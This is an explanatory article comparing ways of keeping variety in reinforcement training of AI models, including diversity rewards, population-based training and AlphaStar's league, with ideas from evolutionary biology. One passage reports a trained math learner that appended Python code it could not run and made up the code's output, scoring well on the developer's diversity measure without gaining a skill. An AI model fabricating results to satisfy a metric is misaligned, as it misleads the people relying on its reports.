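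### How lost variety spreads between questions

If A displacing B doesn't lower pass@k on the problem where it happens, trained models must stop solving some problems for another reason. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) traced the loss to an effect of one question on another.

Researchers treated a whole training run as a series of attempts at the training questions, then gave the untrained model the same number of attempts. They used two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, and two sets of mathematics questions. The models in training solved questions faster at first because they quickly settled on right answers to the easier ones. Later they slowed down, and by the end they had solved fewer questions than the untrained models.

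Under GRPO, a question that the model has never answered correctly contributes no reward signal, because every answer scores 0, so the average and every advantage are also 0. Yet Song and colleagues found that models in training tried fewer different answers on unsolved questions than the untrained models did. This narrowing had spread from the solved questions, since training on the unsolved ones alone would have left the model's answers to them unchanged.

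Because the model has only one set of weights, an update that makes it more decisive about a problem it can solve also makes it more decisive about a problem it can't, where it would do better to keep trying different things. In Ara-2, by contrast, a mutation in an L cell doesn't change the S cells' genes, and it can harm S cells only by changing conditions in the flask they share.

### Paying for rarity inside one model

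B was lost in the three-behaviour example because the rewards were fixed. Suppose instead that each correct method has a total reward of 0.2, split equally among the answers that use it, so the reward for each answer depends on how common its method is. Each answer then gets 0.2/p, where p is the share of answers that use the same method. With A at 30% and B at 10%, an answer that uses A gets 0.67 and one that uses B gets 2.

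| | Method A | Method B | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability before | 30% | 10% | 60% |
| Payoff | 0.67 | 2 | 0 |
| Expected logit change | +0.08 | +0.16 | −0.24 |
| Probability after | 36% | 13% | 52% |

The ratio of A to B now falls from 3.0 to about 2.8, and further updates lower it until the model uses the two methods equally often. If B had started as the more common method, A would have gained on it in the same way. Each method recovers when it is rare, which is characteristic of negative frequency-dependent selection, even though there is only one model. Frequency dependence needs a population, but this can be a stream of outputs if their rewards depend on the mixture.

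The average payoff in this example stays at 0.4 as long as the model uses both methods. Wrong answers still become less common with each update, so the model becomes more accurate. As in the two-type population with frequency-dependent fitness, selection changes the mixture without raising the average score.

The protection is weaker in practice than in the formula, because a method receives its payoff only when the model samples it. At a probability of 0.1%, B would appear in fewer than 1% of groups of eight. When it did appear, its payoff would be 200, so large that the limits on update size would cut most of it off.

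Some standard techniques already contain a reward of this kind. Developers sometimes add an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability over many outputs. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's equations, this bonus raises an answer's score more the rarer the answer is, whether it is insightful or nonsense. The researchers therefore add a second term, which lowers the score of answers that resemble what the model already produces often, and prove that training then settles on one stable mixture of answers. The proof assumes that the model can set the probability of each answer separately.

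Lochab and colleagues apply the correction only among correct answers, shifting credit from common ones to rare ones, which comes close to the fixed prize. They tested three models, each with at most 7 billion weights, on five mathematics benchmarks. In the best cases, they report a gain of 10 percentage points in pass@64 on one benchmark and 45% more variety in the equations that correct answers use. They also report that accuracy on a single attempt held up.

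Song and colleagues tried a cruder version that lowers a response's reward according to how many others in its group give the same final answer. In groups of eight, the average number of different answers rose from 4.8 to 5.4 on unsolved questions and stayed at 2.3 on solved ones. A mathematics question usually has one right answer, so this rule treats different methods of reaching it as the same, and the penalty mostly spreads out the model's wrong guesses. This can help a model find an answer it has not found yet, but it does not directly protect a second way of reaching an answer it already has.

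### Rewarding different routes

*Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (Fu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) proposes Trajectory-guided Joint Policy Optimization (TJPO) as a way to get varied strategies without training a population of models. The method is for agents, models that carry out a task in many steps. The developer decides which differences count by choosing how to describe each attempt in numbers, for example by which places the agent visited. The algorithm then measures how far each attempt is from the others in its group.

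Fu and colleagues give each attempt a bonus based on its average distance from the rest of the group, so an unusual attempt gets more than one that resembles the others. Giving every attempt in a varied group the same bonus would have no effect, because GRPO subtracts the group average, which would rise by the same amount.

They tested the method on simulated household tasks and on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. When they rewarded variety in the places visited, the average distance between successful household attempts rose from 0.086 to 0.132, and the success rate fell from 91.6% to 90.5%. Rewarding variety in the types of action lowered the success rate more, to 86.8%, although another way of measuring the spread avoided that drop. The method rewards variety in failed attempts as well as successful ones, which may be part of the reason for the lower success rates.

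In one task the agent had to put a spray bottle in a cabinet. The ordinary model took the same route in seven of eight attempts, while the TJPO model divided its eight attempts among three routes, all successful. To test whether this variety was useful, the researchers chose tasks with known alternative solutions and made some of the relevant places unavailable. The ordinary model then succeeded 77.9% of the time and the TJPO model 85.4%. When nothing was blocked, the ordinary model was slightly better, at 99.2% against 97.5%.

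### Rewarding a set of answers

Vector Policy Optimization (VPO), a method by Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, rewards several answers together. The model writes three answers in a row, so it can take the earlier ones into account when it writes the later ones. Each answer gets several scores, such as one for each test that a program should pass. The algorithm draws many random weightings of these scores and finds the highest weighted score among the three answers under each weighting. All three answers receive the average of these highest scores as their reward.

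Suppose there are two scores and three possible answers. One specialist scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, another does the reverse, and a compromise scores 0.6 on both. When the weighting is random, either specialist alone averages 0.5 and the compromise averages 0.6, so training for a single best answer favours the compromise. Two copies of the compromise still average 0.6, but the pair of specialists averages 0.75, because one of them does well on whichever score gets more weight. A second copy adds nothing, so the value of an answer depends on what else is in the set.

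The reward applies only within a set, so VPO would not penalise a model that wrote the same three answers every time. TJPO compares separate attempts and would favour any that differed from the others.

On the multi-step reading questions, VPO reached 0.83 with 30 answers and GRPO reached 0.73. In a separate comparison at three answers, GRPO still trailed VPO when given three times as many samples during training. Asking for several answers while keeping a single fixed score did worse than either method, at 0.63, so training had to encourage varied answers as well as allow them. Another method, which directly rewards the best of several answers, scored 0.80 and narrowly beat VPO on the tool-use task.

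On programming problems, GRPO was better with one attempt and VPO with many. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues also ran a search program that used each model to look for better solutions over 200 rounds, on 32 problems that neither model had solved in 30 attempts. The VPO model kept finding new solutions after the GRPO model had stalled. VPO didn't help on a dataset where the five scores nearly always agreed, because different answers had little to specialise in. On the maze task, VPO scored 0.59, well above GRPO but below the untrained model's 0.71.

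### What shared weights rule out

With these training methods, one set of weights can imitate negative frequency dependence and so keep some variety. It is less clear how firmly the methods protect that variety, because the experiments mostly measure how varied a model is during or after training. A stricter test would follow the bacterial one by training a model until it rarely uses a certain approach, then switching on the reward for rarity and checking whether the approach comes back.

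Speciation is much harder to imitate. A model can hold many specialised behaviours and use different ones for different prompts, and an improvement to one may benefit the rest. But the behaviours cannot separate as species do, because every update for one changes weights that the others also use, as the unsolved mathematics questions showed. A reward for rarity can counteract the loss of a useful behaviour once it has started to fade, but the next update may erode it again.

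Even training one model to act as several specialists can fail. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained a model that took the desired weighting of the scores as an input, so it could have learned a different strategy for each weighting. On the maze task, it learned to ignore the weighting and performed identically for all of them. Two separate models could have specialised without interfering with each other, and developers sometimes train several models with an added training term that encourages them to differ.

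Training one set of weights involves no competition between lineages, so when an update makes the model worse, no other lineage can take its place. A developer can go back to a saved copy, but that copy has not improved since it was saved, as a competing lineage would have.

The variety that survives in one model also depends on what the developer thought to reward. TJPO requires the developer to decide that places visited matter, VPO requires a reward with several parts, and the fixed prize of 0.2 requires a way to tell A from B. In Ara-2, cells that live on acetate evolved without anyone first defining that as a different way of life.

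## Population-based training: several learners, one winning line

Population-based training (PBT) trains several models in parallel and periodically overwrites weak ones with copies of strong ones. Unlike training a single model, this lets lineages compete.

Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind introduced population-based training (PBT) in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (2017) as a way to set hyperparameters. These are training settings such as the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Good values are hard to guess and may change during training. A researcher can try values in one run after another, which is slow, or start many runs at once with different values, which uses computing power on runs that began badly. PBT also starts many runs at once, but moves computing power to the promising ones along the way.

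### How the copying works

Each member of the population trains by ordinary updates, with its own weights and settings. After a fixed amount of training, the algorithm evaluates the member and compares its score with the others' scores. In one version, a member in the bottom 20% receives the weights and settings of a random member from the top 20%. The algorithm then multiplies each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2, so that the copy trains differently from the original when training resumes.

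An overwritten model inherits everything its donor has learned and continues from there, whereas a young squirrel has to learn for itself where the good hiding places are. Jaderberg and colleagues note that earlier algorithms of this kind were called Lamarckian, after the naturalist who believed that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life.

"Population Based Training of Neural Networks" compared population-based training (PBT) with the same number of separate runs at random settings. On 15 tasks in a simulated 3D world, PBT raised the best agent's average score from 93% of human performance to 106%. Part of the gain came from better settings. Copying also helped, because when one agent happened to explore in the right place, others soon received its weights and could build on the discovery.

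### One founder left

Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for two of their experiments, one with image generators and one with agents that play Atari games. In each experiment, all the final models descended from a single starting model.

A takeover needs very few rounds. Suppose a population has eight members and the best line overwrites the two worst members each round. If its copies stay ahead of the rest, the line grows from one member to three, five, seven and finally all eight. The size of its lead doesn't matter, because the rule uses only rank. In the two-type formula, a type with a constant 5% advantage needs about 80 generations to go from one-eighth of the population to seven-eighths, whereas the same change takes three rounds under this rule.

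Descendants of a single founder can still diverge, as L and S did in Lenski's flasks. In PBT, the number of founders with surviving descendants can never rise, because a line that disappears leaves nothing to copy and no new founders join. Chance would eventually reduce that number to one even if all members scored the same. It matters more whether separate branches persist, and Jaderberg and colleagues saw large branches survive for a long time before one prevailed. Selection had not yet removed that diversity, but nothing in the copying rule helps a branch once it becomes rare.

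The rule also fails the test of whether a member's score depends on its rivals, because an agent that plays an Atari game alone gets the same score whatever the other members do. Rivals determine only whether that score is high enough for the agent to keep its place. Lineages therefore compete for a limited number of slots, but without frequency-dependent selection.

Later researchers tried to slow the takeover. *IMPALA* (2018) describes a trial period of 20 million frames of play without copying, because very fast early adaptation reduced diversity. Its PBT runs also varied the settings of members that had not just received a copy. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) points out that selection on current scores favours settings that raise scores quickly, and that a population can end up performing worse than a single model trained on a good schedule set by hand.

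*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) reports that diversity collapse can make PBT fail even when the settings are not the cause. Copying less often gives members more time to escape a dead end, but it only slows the takeover by one line. Designers of evolutionary algorithms usually add niching, a penalty on whatever reduces diversity, which PBT had not directly adopted. *Regularized Evolutionary Population-Based Training* (2020) moves towards it by selecting partly for novelty.

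### Eight language models in competition

Researchers had used PBT mostly to train agents that play games or control robots. Xu and colleagues applied it to reinforcement fine-tuning of language models, in a version called Population-Based Post-Training (PBPT). PBPT gives all its learners the same task, whereas PopuLoRA trains separate populations of teachers and students.

The main experiments use eight learners. Each is an adapter, a small set of trainable weights added to a frozen model. The frozen model is Qwen3.5-9B for one benchmark and Qwen3.5-4B for the other three. The four benchmarks are Enigmata (logic puzzles such as Sudoku and Minesweeper), Nemotron (a mixture that includes science questions, mathematics and programming), Gaia2 (assistant tasks in simulated email and calendar apps) and AppWorld (tasks that an agent completes by writing code to operate apps). The baseline is the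 eight independent training runs described earlier, with the same computing budget.

After each evaluation, PBPT compares a learner with the others at the same amount of computing time. Comparing them by number of updates would be unfair, because some settings make updates far slower than others. The algorithm leaves the top three of the eight learners alone and may change only the bottom two.

PBPT treats those two according to how far they trail the leader. Suppose the leader scores 80% on the held-out validation problems and the eight scores have a standard deviation of 3 points. The threshold for replacement is the standard deviation or 5% of the leader's score, whichever is larger, so here it is 4 points. The threshold for changing settings is 2% of the leader's score, or 1.6 points. PBPT would overwrite a learner at 75%, change some settings of a learner at 77% but keep its weights,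 and leave a learner at 79% as it is.

An overwritten learner receives all its weights from one donor, which is either one of the three leaders or a saved earlier version that scored at least as well as the current best. For each setting, the learner randomly keeps its own value or takes the donor's, and the algorithm then varies some of these values.

Xu and colleagues replace learners sparingly because validation scores are noisy and frequent copying would reduce the population's diversity. Enigmata has 229 validation puzzles with two attempts at each, so chance alone can move a score by a point or two. The eight-member Enigmata run still included 82 replacements, far more than the seven needed for the takeover in the earlier example, so one line could displace the rest even under these rules.

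### Better on average, barely better at the top

PBPT had a higher average score than the independent runs on all four benchmarks. The Enigmata results show where the improvement came from. The researchers trained each population twice, once from hand-tuned settings and once from plausible but poor ones, and averaged the scores over the last fifth of training.

| Enigmata test accuracy (%) | Mean of eight | Best on validation | Worst on validation |
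|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned settings, independent runs | 75.40 | 78.00 | 73.03 |
| Tuned settings, PBPT | 77.59 | 78.12 | 77.03 |
| Tuned settings, PBPT with copying only | 77.73 | 77.76 | 77.54 |
| Poor settings, independent runs | 40.87 | 45.86 | 26.70 |
| Poor settings, PBPT | 76.40 | 76.74 | 75.79 |
| Poor settings, PBPT with copying only | 70.07 | 70.47 | 69.68 |

A developer who needs one model would choose the learner that does best on validation. When training starts from tuned settings, PBPT improves that learner's test score by only 0.12 points. The mean rises by more than 2 points because the weaker learners catch up, and the gap between best and worst shrinks from about 5 points to about 1.

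Enigmata is an unusually hard case for PBPT because the tuned baseline was already strong. On Nemotron, the best learner's score rose from 56.81% to 62.03%. On the harder of AppWorld's two test sets, PBPT had the higher mean, but its best learner scored 64.24%, compared with 68.35% for the best independent learner.

The eight PBPT learners copied from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among eight separate trials would be. A repeat of the whole Nemotron experiment with a different random seed does provide a separate trial, and its population mean was 59.76%, close to the original 60.57%.

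The difference is much larger when training starts from poor settings, at 76.40% against 40.87%. The independent runs improved at first, then got worse and didn't recover. The comparison somewhat exaggerates what a population adds because it covers only the end of training. A developer with one model could have gone back to a copy saved before the decline, although that copy would still have had the poor settings.

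### Copying weights or finding settings

PBPT both copies weights and varies settings, and either could explain its results. Xu and colleagues tested copying alone by keeping every learner on the same settings throughout, so the lineages differed only through chance events in training. This version did as well as full PBPT when it started from tuned settings, and it reached 70.07% when it started from poor ones. In the second case, copying alone recovered most of what the independent runs had lost, and varying the settings added another 6 points.

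They also tested whether PBPT had simply discovered settings that any single run could use. They combined the Nemotron population's final settings into one configuration, using the median for most numerical settings and a majority vote for the rest, and trained eight new independent learners with it. These learners did better than the original independent runs but worse than PBPT.

That test alone can't establish that copying weights matters, because the settings in a PBPT population also change over time. On Enigmata, the learning rate first rose and then fell, which a fixed configuration cannot reproduce. In another Nemotron experiment, learners could vary their settings during training but never copy from each other. Their mean was 52.19%, compared with 49.28% for the independent runs and 60.57% for full PBPT. Competition between lineages therefore accounts for much of PBPT's improvement,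 at least on that benchmark.

### Similar scores and similar behaviour

Frequent copying makes it likely that the eight PBPT learners became alike, but the narrower range of scores does not establish this. Two models that each solve 77% of the puzzles may fail on different ones or solve the same ones by different methods, and models with scores 5 points apart may behave in nearly the same way. Measuring behavioural diversity would require comparing the learners' answers.

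In a larger run with 16 members, Xu and colleagues tracked policy entropy, a measure of the variety within each learner. It is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Once answer length had settled, accuracy tended to rise as entropy fell. The same happens when single models undergo reinforcement fine-tuning, and training alongside rivals did not prevent it.

The population did stay varied in its settings. Learners could use either of two training algorithms, GSPO and RLOO, both related to GRPO, and both remained in use throughout the Enigmata run that started from tuned settings. But random changes keep reintroducing whichever algorithm has become less common, so its survival isn't evidence that selection protects it. Similarly, a harmful mutation can persist indefinitely in a population of bacteria if new copies arise as fast as selection removes them.

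PBT restores competition between lineages but scores every member on a fixed test, so it lacks the advantage of being rare that kept both L and S in the flask. A developer who wants variety to last has to add that advantage separately.

### Rewarding distance from the others

*Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hedayatian, Shah and colleagues, 2026) does this by making each learner's reward depend on how close its behaviour is to that of the others. In the paper's method, Repulsive Population Policy Optimization (RePPO), the developer must first describe behaviour as a list of numbers. For a simulated walking robot, these might be the fraction of time each foot touches the ground. The distance between two learners is then the distance between their lists.

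The method starts from an objective for the whole population:

S = Σ fᵢ − Σ √(fᵢ fⱼ) × exp(−dᵢⱼ² / ℓ²)

The first sum runs over all members and the second over all pairs. Each f is a member's score on the task, d is the distance between two members' behaviour, and ℓ sets how far apart two members must be before they stop interfering with each other.

Suppose two members each score 1. If they behave identically, the penalty is 1 and the total is 1, so the second member adds nothing. If the distance between them equals ℓ, the penalty is about 0.37 and the total is about 1.63. If they are very far apart, the penalty is close to 0 and the total is nearly 2.

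Hedayatian and colleagues prove that a learner can follow this objective by ordinary reinforcement learning with an adjusted reward. This reward combines the task reward with a push away from similar members, which the algorithm recalculates every round. The push is strongest at a moderate distance and fades for members that are far apart. It is zero for members that behave identically, since no direction then points away from the other, but small chance differences are enough to start the separation.

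In RePPO, a learner's reward depends on its neighbours, and a behaviour earns less reward when others already share it. This is negative frequency dependence. But RePPO never overwrites one learner with another, so a run that starts with five lineages ends with five. Standard PBT does overwrite learners, but it gives no advantage to rare behaviours.

### When getting worse pays

In the exact objective, the penalty for each pair of learners grows with the scores of both, so a learner can reduce the penalty either by moving away from the other or by doing the task worse. Hedayatian and colleagues had to change the objective because of this flaw.

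Four identical learners, each with a score of 1, are enough to cause the problem. If one of them improves by a small amount, the first sum rises by that amount. The learner also belongs to three overlapping pairs, and the penalty for each rises by half that amount. The objective therefore changes by 1 − 3/2 = −0.5 times the improvement, which means it rises when the learner gets slightly worse.

This kind of crowding is common early in training, before the learners have found different ways to behave. When Hedayatian and colleagues used the exact objective to train a population of 32 simulated humanoids to move forward, training collapsed in every run. The best learner averaged a score of 282, compared with 8,336 under the altered method. Learners that had learned poor behaviour, such as falling over immediately, did not recover.

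The S cells in Lenski's flasks can live on acetate, but a humanoid that falls over has no comparable niche. The objective rewards it for being less similar to the other learners, whether or not it has found another useful behavior.

RePPO therefore always keeps the full task reward, uses the objective only to calculate the push, and limits how strong the push can be. A learner is always rewarded for doing the task better, although the two parts of its reward can still conflict. With the limit set at eight times its usual value, the humanoids' mean score fell from 6,200 to 4,691, while their diversity hardly changed.

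### Five styles of mathematics

In the language-model experiment, Hedayatian and colleagues trained five adapters on one frozen model to solve mathematics problems. They ran the experiment with Qwen3-1.7B and with Granite-4.1-3B. Only correct answers earned a reward. Each solution was also scored on four features: how much of it was Python code, how often the learner checked its work, how much of it used mathematical notation, and how much used lists and headings. Incorrect solutions counted as neutral on all four, so a learner could not become distinctive by writing wrong answers in an unusual style.

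For comparison, the researchers trained five adapters the same way but with the push turned off. They measured diversity with the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of distinct behaviours, from 1 if all five learners behave alike to 5 if they have almost nothing in common. They also trained a simple classifier to identify which learner wrote a solution from its words, a task where guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

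| | Accuracy on one attempt | Vendi score | Author identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, independent | 42.3% | 1.04 | 41% |
| Qwen3, RePPO | 41.3% | 1.85 | 82% |
| Granite, independent | 56.0% | 1.03 | 53% |
| Granite, RePPO | 55.0% | 2.57 | 81% |

The independent adapters could already be told apart at a rate above chance, so different random seeds produce some differences in style. RePPO made these differences much larger but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. Style instructions to the untrained models were a poor substitute, since they never raised the Vendi score above 1.11 and lowered accuracy by 4 to 7 points.

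The greater variety did not help the population solve more problems. With 40 attempts spread across the five learners, the Qwen3 population solved 71.5% of the problems with RePPO and 71.3% without it. The Granite population solved 79.1% with RePPO and 79.3% without it. Hedayatian and colleagues acknowledge that their learners differed mostly in presentation rather than strategy. On one problem about seating girls and boys in a row, all five Qwen3 learners used the same method and wrote it up differently.

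One Qwen3 learner included Python code in 92% of its solutions, nearly always after it had solved the problem in words. It couldn't run the code, so it made up the output, which matched the real output only about half the time. This learner scored well on the developer's measure of difference without gaining a useful skill.

Better measures of behaviour can produce more useful variety. In the Atari game Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, the researchers described each agent's behaviour by where the submarine travels. Every independently trained agent stayed near the sea floor. RePPO pushed some agents into shallower water, and in four of five runs the best one operated just below the surface, where it outscored every independent agent. Unlike headings and lists, which have little to do with how a model reasons, depth is part of how an agent plays Seaquest.

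### The price of a population

A population can finish in about the same time as one run, but it needs many more computers. For three of the benchmarks, each PBPT population trained eight learners on four GPUs each for 66 hours, a total of 2,112 GPU-hours. One independent learner used 264. Xu and colleagues gave the independent runs the same total computing budget as the population, so their results show that eight learners do better on average when they copy from one another. They didn't test one learner with eight times the budget, which is the comparison that matters most to people who, like Pope, would put the computing power into one large run.

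Whether a population is worth the extra compute depends partly on how much is already known about the task. With tuned settings on Enigmata, a population uses eight times as much compute as one run and improves on the average run by about 2 points. But the 2,112 hours don't include the trial runs the researchers used to find those settings. Starting from poor settings, PBPT still reached 76.40%, while independent runs with tuned settings averaged 75.40%. For a new task, a population may therefore replace some of the trial runs that a single lineage would need first.

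Small populations also benefit less from PBT. In Jaderberg and colleagues' experiments on Ms. Pac-Man, PBT raised the score from 6,506 to 9,001 with eighty agents, but lowered it from 5,635 to 5,509 with ten. They found that populations of ten or fewer gave less reliable and sometimes worse results, and recommended at least twenty. Large populations are practical for very small networks. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes a population of 500 that learned to balance a pole on a cart. They are less practical for language models. When Xu and colleagues doubled their population to 16, which took twice the computing power, the best single test result on Enigmata rose from 79.36% to 80.96%.

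Adapters reduce the storage a population needs. In the RePPO experiment where Qwen3 learners wrote solutions, each adapter had about 35 million weights, so five of them took little space beside the 1.7 billion weights of the model they shared. But each learner still had to write and learn from its own 1,024 solutions every round. With a fixed amount of computation, adding learners leaves less training for each. When Hedayatian and colleagues divided the same amount of simulated experience among more humanoids, the Vendi score rose from 3.76 with 8 learners to 6.97 with 64. The mean score was highest with 16 or 32 learners and fell by about a tenth between 32 and 64.

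## The StarCraft II league: opponents that make success depend on the population

In standard PBT, an agent's score at an Atari game doesn't depend on what the other agents do. When learners play each other, however, a change in the mix of opponents can change which learner does best. Competitive games are therefore a natural way to bring frequency-dependent selection into training.

### Rock, paper, scissors

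Suppose a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. If r, p and s are the shares of opponents who play rock, paper and scissors, rock earns s − p on average, paper earns r − s, and scissors earns p − r. In a population of 80% rock, 10% paper and 10% scissors, paper earns 0.7 and scissors earns −0.7. If paper then spreads to 80% and the other two fall to 10% each, paper earns 0 and scissors earns 0.7. The population's average score is always 0 because every win is another player's loss, so selection can keep replacing one move with another without raising that average.

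In self-play, a learner trains against itself, an earlier copy of itself or another learner. In the simplest version, it always plays its latest self. In rock-paper-scissors, a learner that plays rock would learn to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, with each version beating the one before. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a post about the company's StarCraft program, uses this example to explain forgetting, in which a learner keeps improving against itself but can no longer beat its older versions.

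An older method, fictitious play, avoids this by choosing the best reply to the whole history of play. The table shows what happens if the learner starts with rock and keeps its current move when two moves tie for best.

| Rounds played | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| 109 | 26% | 33% | 41% |
| 9,964 | 34% | 33% | 33% |

Over the learner's whole history, the shares of rock, paper and scissors approach one third each, which is the game's Nash equilibrium, a mixture that no opponent can beat on average. But the learner never stops cycling. After the opening rock, it plays paper 3 times, scissors 6 times, rock 9 times, and so on, with each run three rounds longer than the last. At any moment it plays a single move, and an opponent who knows which one can beat it.

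Fictitious play reaches an equilibrium in this sense in every two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample* (2022) describes the games that Lloyd Shapley devised in 1964 to show that it can fail to do so when the two players' payoffs do not cancel out. In these games the runs grow exponentially, so the shares never settle. According to *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026), the standard equation for selection in a large population also ends up in a cycle in these games, so a population can cycle just as a single learner can.

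### When one lineage is enough

Self-play with one lineage has worked very well in chess and Go. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, explain why it works in some games but not others. They call a game transitive if the result depends only on the difference between the players' ratings. In such a game, one player's advantage over another is the same against any mix of opponents, like A's constant 5% advantage in the two-type formula. A version that beats its predecessor therefore also beats all earlier ones. Self-play also supplies opponents of a suitable strength. This matters because a learner that nearly always wins gets almost no signal about how to improve.

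In a cyclic game, a player's wins against some opponents balance its losses against others, so no player is best. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of the kind they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Self-play makes progress on the transitive part, but on the cyclic part it can cycle through strategies without making progress.

Saving old copies helps with the cyclic part and doesn't require a second lineage. The learner in the table played only against its own past. But that past contains only strategies the learner has already tried, so if it has never played scissors, its history gives it no reason to prepare for scissors.

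### AlphaStar's league

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players build armies and fight in real time, each seeing only part of the map. Each player chooses one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units. Strategies often beat one another in cycles, for example when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In 2019 DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top human league, with all three races, and placed above 99.8% of officially ranked players.

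*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes how AlphaStar was trained. Each learner first imitated human play from 971,000 recorded games. Twelve learners then trained by reinforcement learning for 44 days, regularly adding frozen copies of themselves to a shared pool of opponents, the league. By the end, the league had almost 900 players.

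The twelve learners had different tasks. Three main agents, one per race, were trained to beat all the other players. They spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% against past players of all kinds. The other 15% were against saved main agents that they could no longer beat and past main exploiters. The training program saved a copy of each main agent every 2 billion steps and never reset the agents themselves.

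The three main exploiters were trained to find weaknesses in the main agents. They played against the current main agents, and when they won less than 20% of the time, they also trained against saved versions of them. The program saved a main exploiter when it beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps if it had not. It then reset the exploiter to the version trained only to imitate humans.

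Six league exploiters looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. The program saved each one when it won more than 70% of its games against every player, or after 2 billion steps. Once saved, a league exploiter had a 25% chance of being reset. Exploiters did not need to be good at StarCraft in general. DeepMind compares them to friends who help a player practise by exposing the player's flaws instead of trying to beat every opponent.

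### Choosing opponents by difficulty

Playing every past opponent equally often wastes games on those that the learner already beats almost every time. Vinyals and colleagues instead used prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP). If x is the learner's current chance of beating an opponent, the probability of choosing opponent B is

f(x_B) / Σ f(x_C)

where the sum runs over all the candidates C. The usual weighting was f(x) = (1 − x)^k, which favours the opponents that are hardest to beat, and more strongly as k rises. Main exploiters and struggling main agents used f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents of about the same strength. With four candidates and k = 2, the choices would be as follows.

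| Chance of beating the opponent | Equal weighting | (1 − x)² | x(1 − x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| 75% | 25% | 7% | 30% |
| 50% | 25% | 29% | 40% |
| 25% | 25% | 64% | 30% |

PFSP gives a rare but effective counter-strategy far more influence than equal weighting would. Suppose a main agent beats 899 saved players 95% of the time and one exploiter only 10% of the time. With equal weighting, the agent would meet the exploiter in about one game in 900 and could ignore it with little effect on its overall win rate. With the squared weighting, it would meet the exploiter in 26% of games. In nature, by contrast, prey usually meet a kind of predator roughly in proportion to its numbers, however dangerous it is.

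### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of the system in a smaller setting with one map and only Protoss players. They gave the main agents an Elo rating, as used in chess, based on games against a fixed set of test opponents. To measure forgetting, they also recorded each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training. The results below are for leagues of main agents only.

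| Choice of opponents | Rating | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| All past players equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players by PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Latest self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half latest self, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play alone produced a rating only 21 points below the mixture's, so a developer who looked only at ratings would hardly have noticed its main fault, which was forgetting. Playing past versions prevented much of the forgetting but was slow to produce strong players. The mixture prevented much of the forgetting and produced strong players faster.

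Adding main exploiters raised the main agents' rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The researchers also compared whole leagues, with each using its best mixture of players against the other. This measured how well a league exploits others and resists exploitation. Main agents alone scored 6%, the league with main exploiters 35%, and the full league 62%. The ratings may favour main agents that had trained against exploiters, because the test opponents included 40 early exploiters from a full league. Still, the gain at each step fits the idea that a lineage's own history leaves out strategies it needs to face.

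Human games raised the rating more than the exploiters did. Without any human data, the rating was 149. Starting from imitation raised it to 1,020, and also penalising departures from human play and rewarding agents for following strategies sampled from human games raised it to 1,540. Those last two measures added 520 points, compared with 284 for the exploiters. Much of the league's variety therefore came from another population, the human players whose games the agents had copied.

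### How far the league resembles a population

Arulkumaran, Cully and Togelius (2019) compare the preliminary version of AlphaStar, which DeepMind revealed in January 2019, with evolutionary algorithms. They see in it Lamarckian evolution, competitive co-evolution and quality diversity (the search for many different good solutions). Competitive co-evolution also describes the final league well, because the main agents and exploiters adapt to each other. The comparison with natural selection is weaker in other respects.

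A saved StarCraft player can't go extinct, because it stays in the league even if it loses every game. Each strain in the colicin cycle, by contrast, survived only as long as it kept spreading somewhere on the plate. A saved player also stops learning, much as a sample in Lenski's freezer stops evolving.

Learners that lose aren't replaced either. The rules of the final league include no takeovers like those in PBT, so the same twelve learners train from start to finish, whatever their results. An exploiter that wins gets a copy into the league sooner, but one that fails still gets a copy in eventually.

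Unlike the acetate specialists in Ara-2, the exploiters had a niche because Vinyals and colleagues decided in advance that the league needed learners to attack the main agents. They also reset each main exploiter to its starting point after saving a copy, so later exploiters did not build on the tricks it had learned. The reset gives the next exploiter a chance to find a different weakness, but no pressure within the league would maintain that variety without the resets.

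Of the four dynamics, frequency dependence is clearly present, because a learner's reward depends on whom it plays. PFSP changes its form by selecting opponents by how difficult they are instead of how common they are. Speciation is present only in a limited sense. The learners' weights never mix, but the designers separated the learners at the outset, and resets end many exploiter branches early.

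PFSP only partly resembles the recovery from rarity that can maintain diversity in a population. If a main agent loses the ability to beat an old strategy, its win rate against the saved player that uses it falls, PFSP schedules more of those games, and the agent can relearn the counter. This can restore the main agent's ability to counter the strategy, but it doesn't cause any lineage that plays the strategy to grow.

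The results among the main agents look more like replacement than coexistence. At each point in training, the researchers calculated the mixture of saved players that was hardest to exploit, and it consisted mostly of recent ones. One main agent entered the mixture on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents completely dominated it. Rock–paper–scissors cycles still occurred, but mainly with exploiters. Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 cycles that involved at least one exploiter and only about 200 among main agents alone. Most sets of three players include an exploiter, so these counts exaggerate the contrast. Still, recent main agents consistently beat both older main agents and exploiters.

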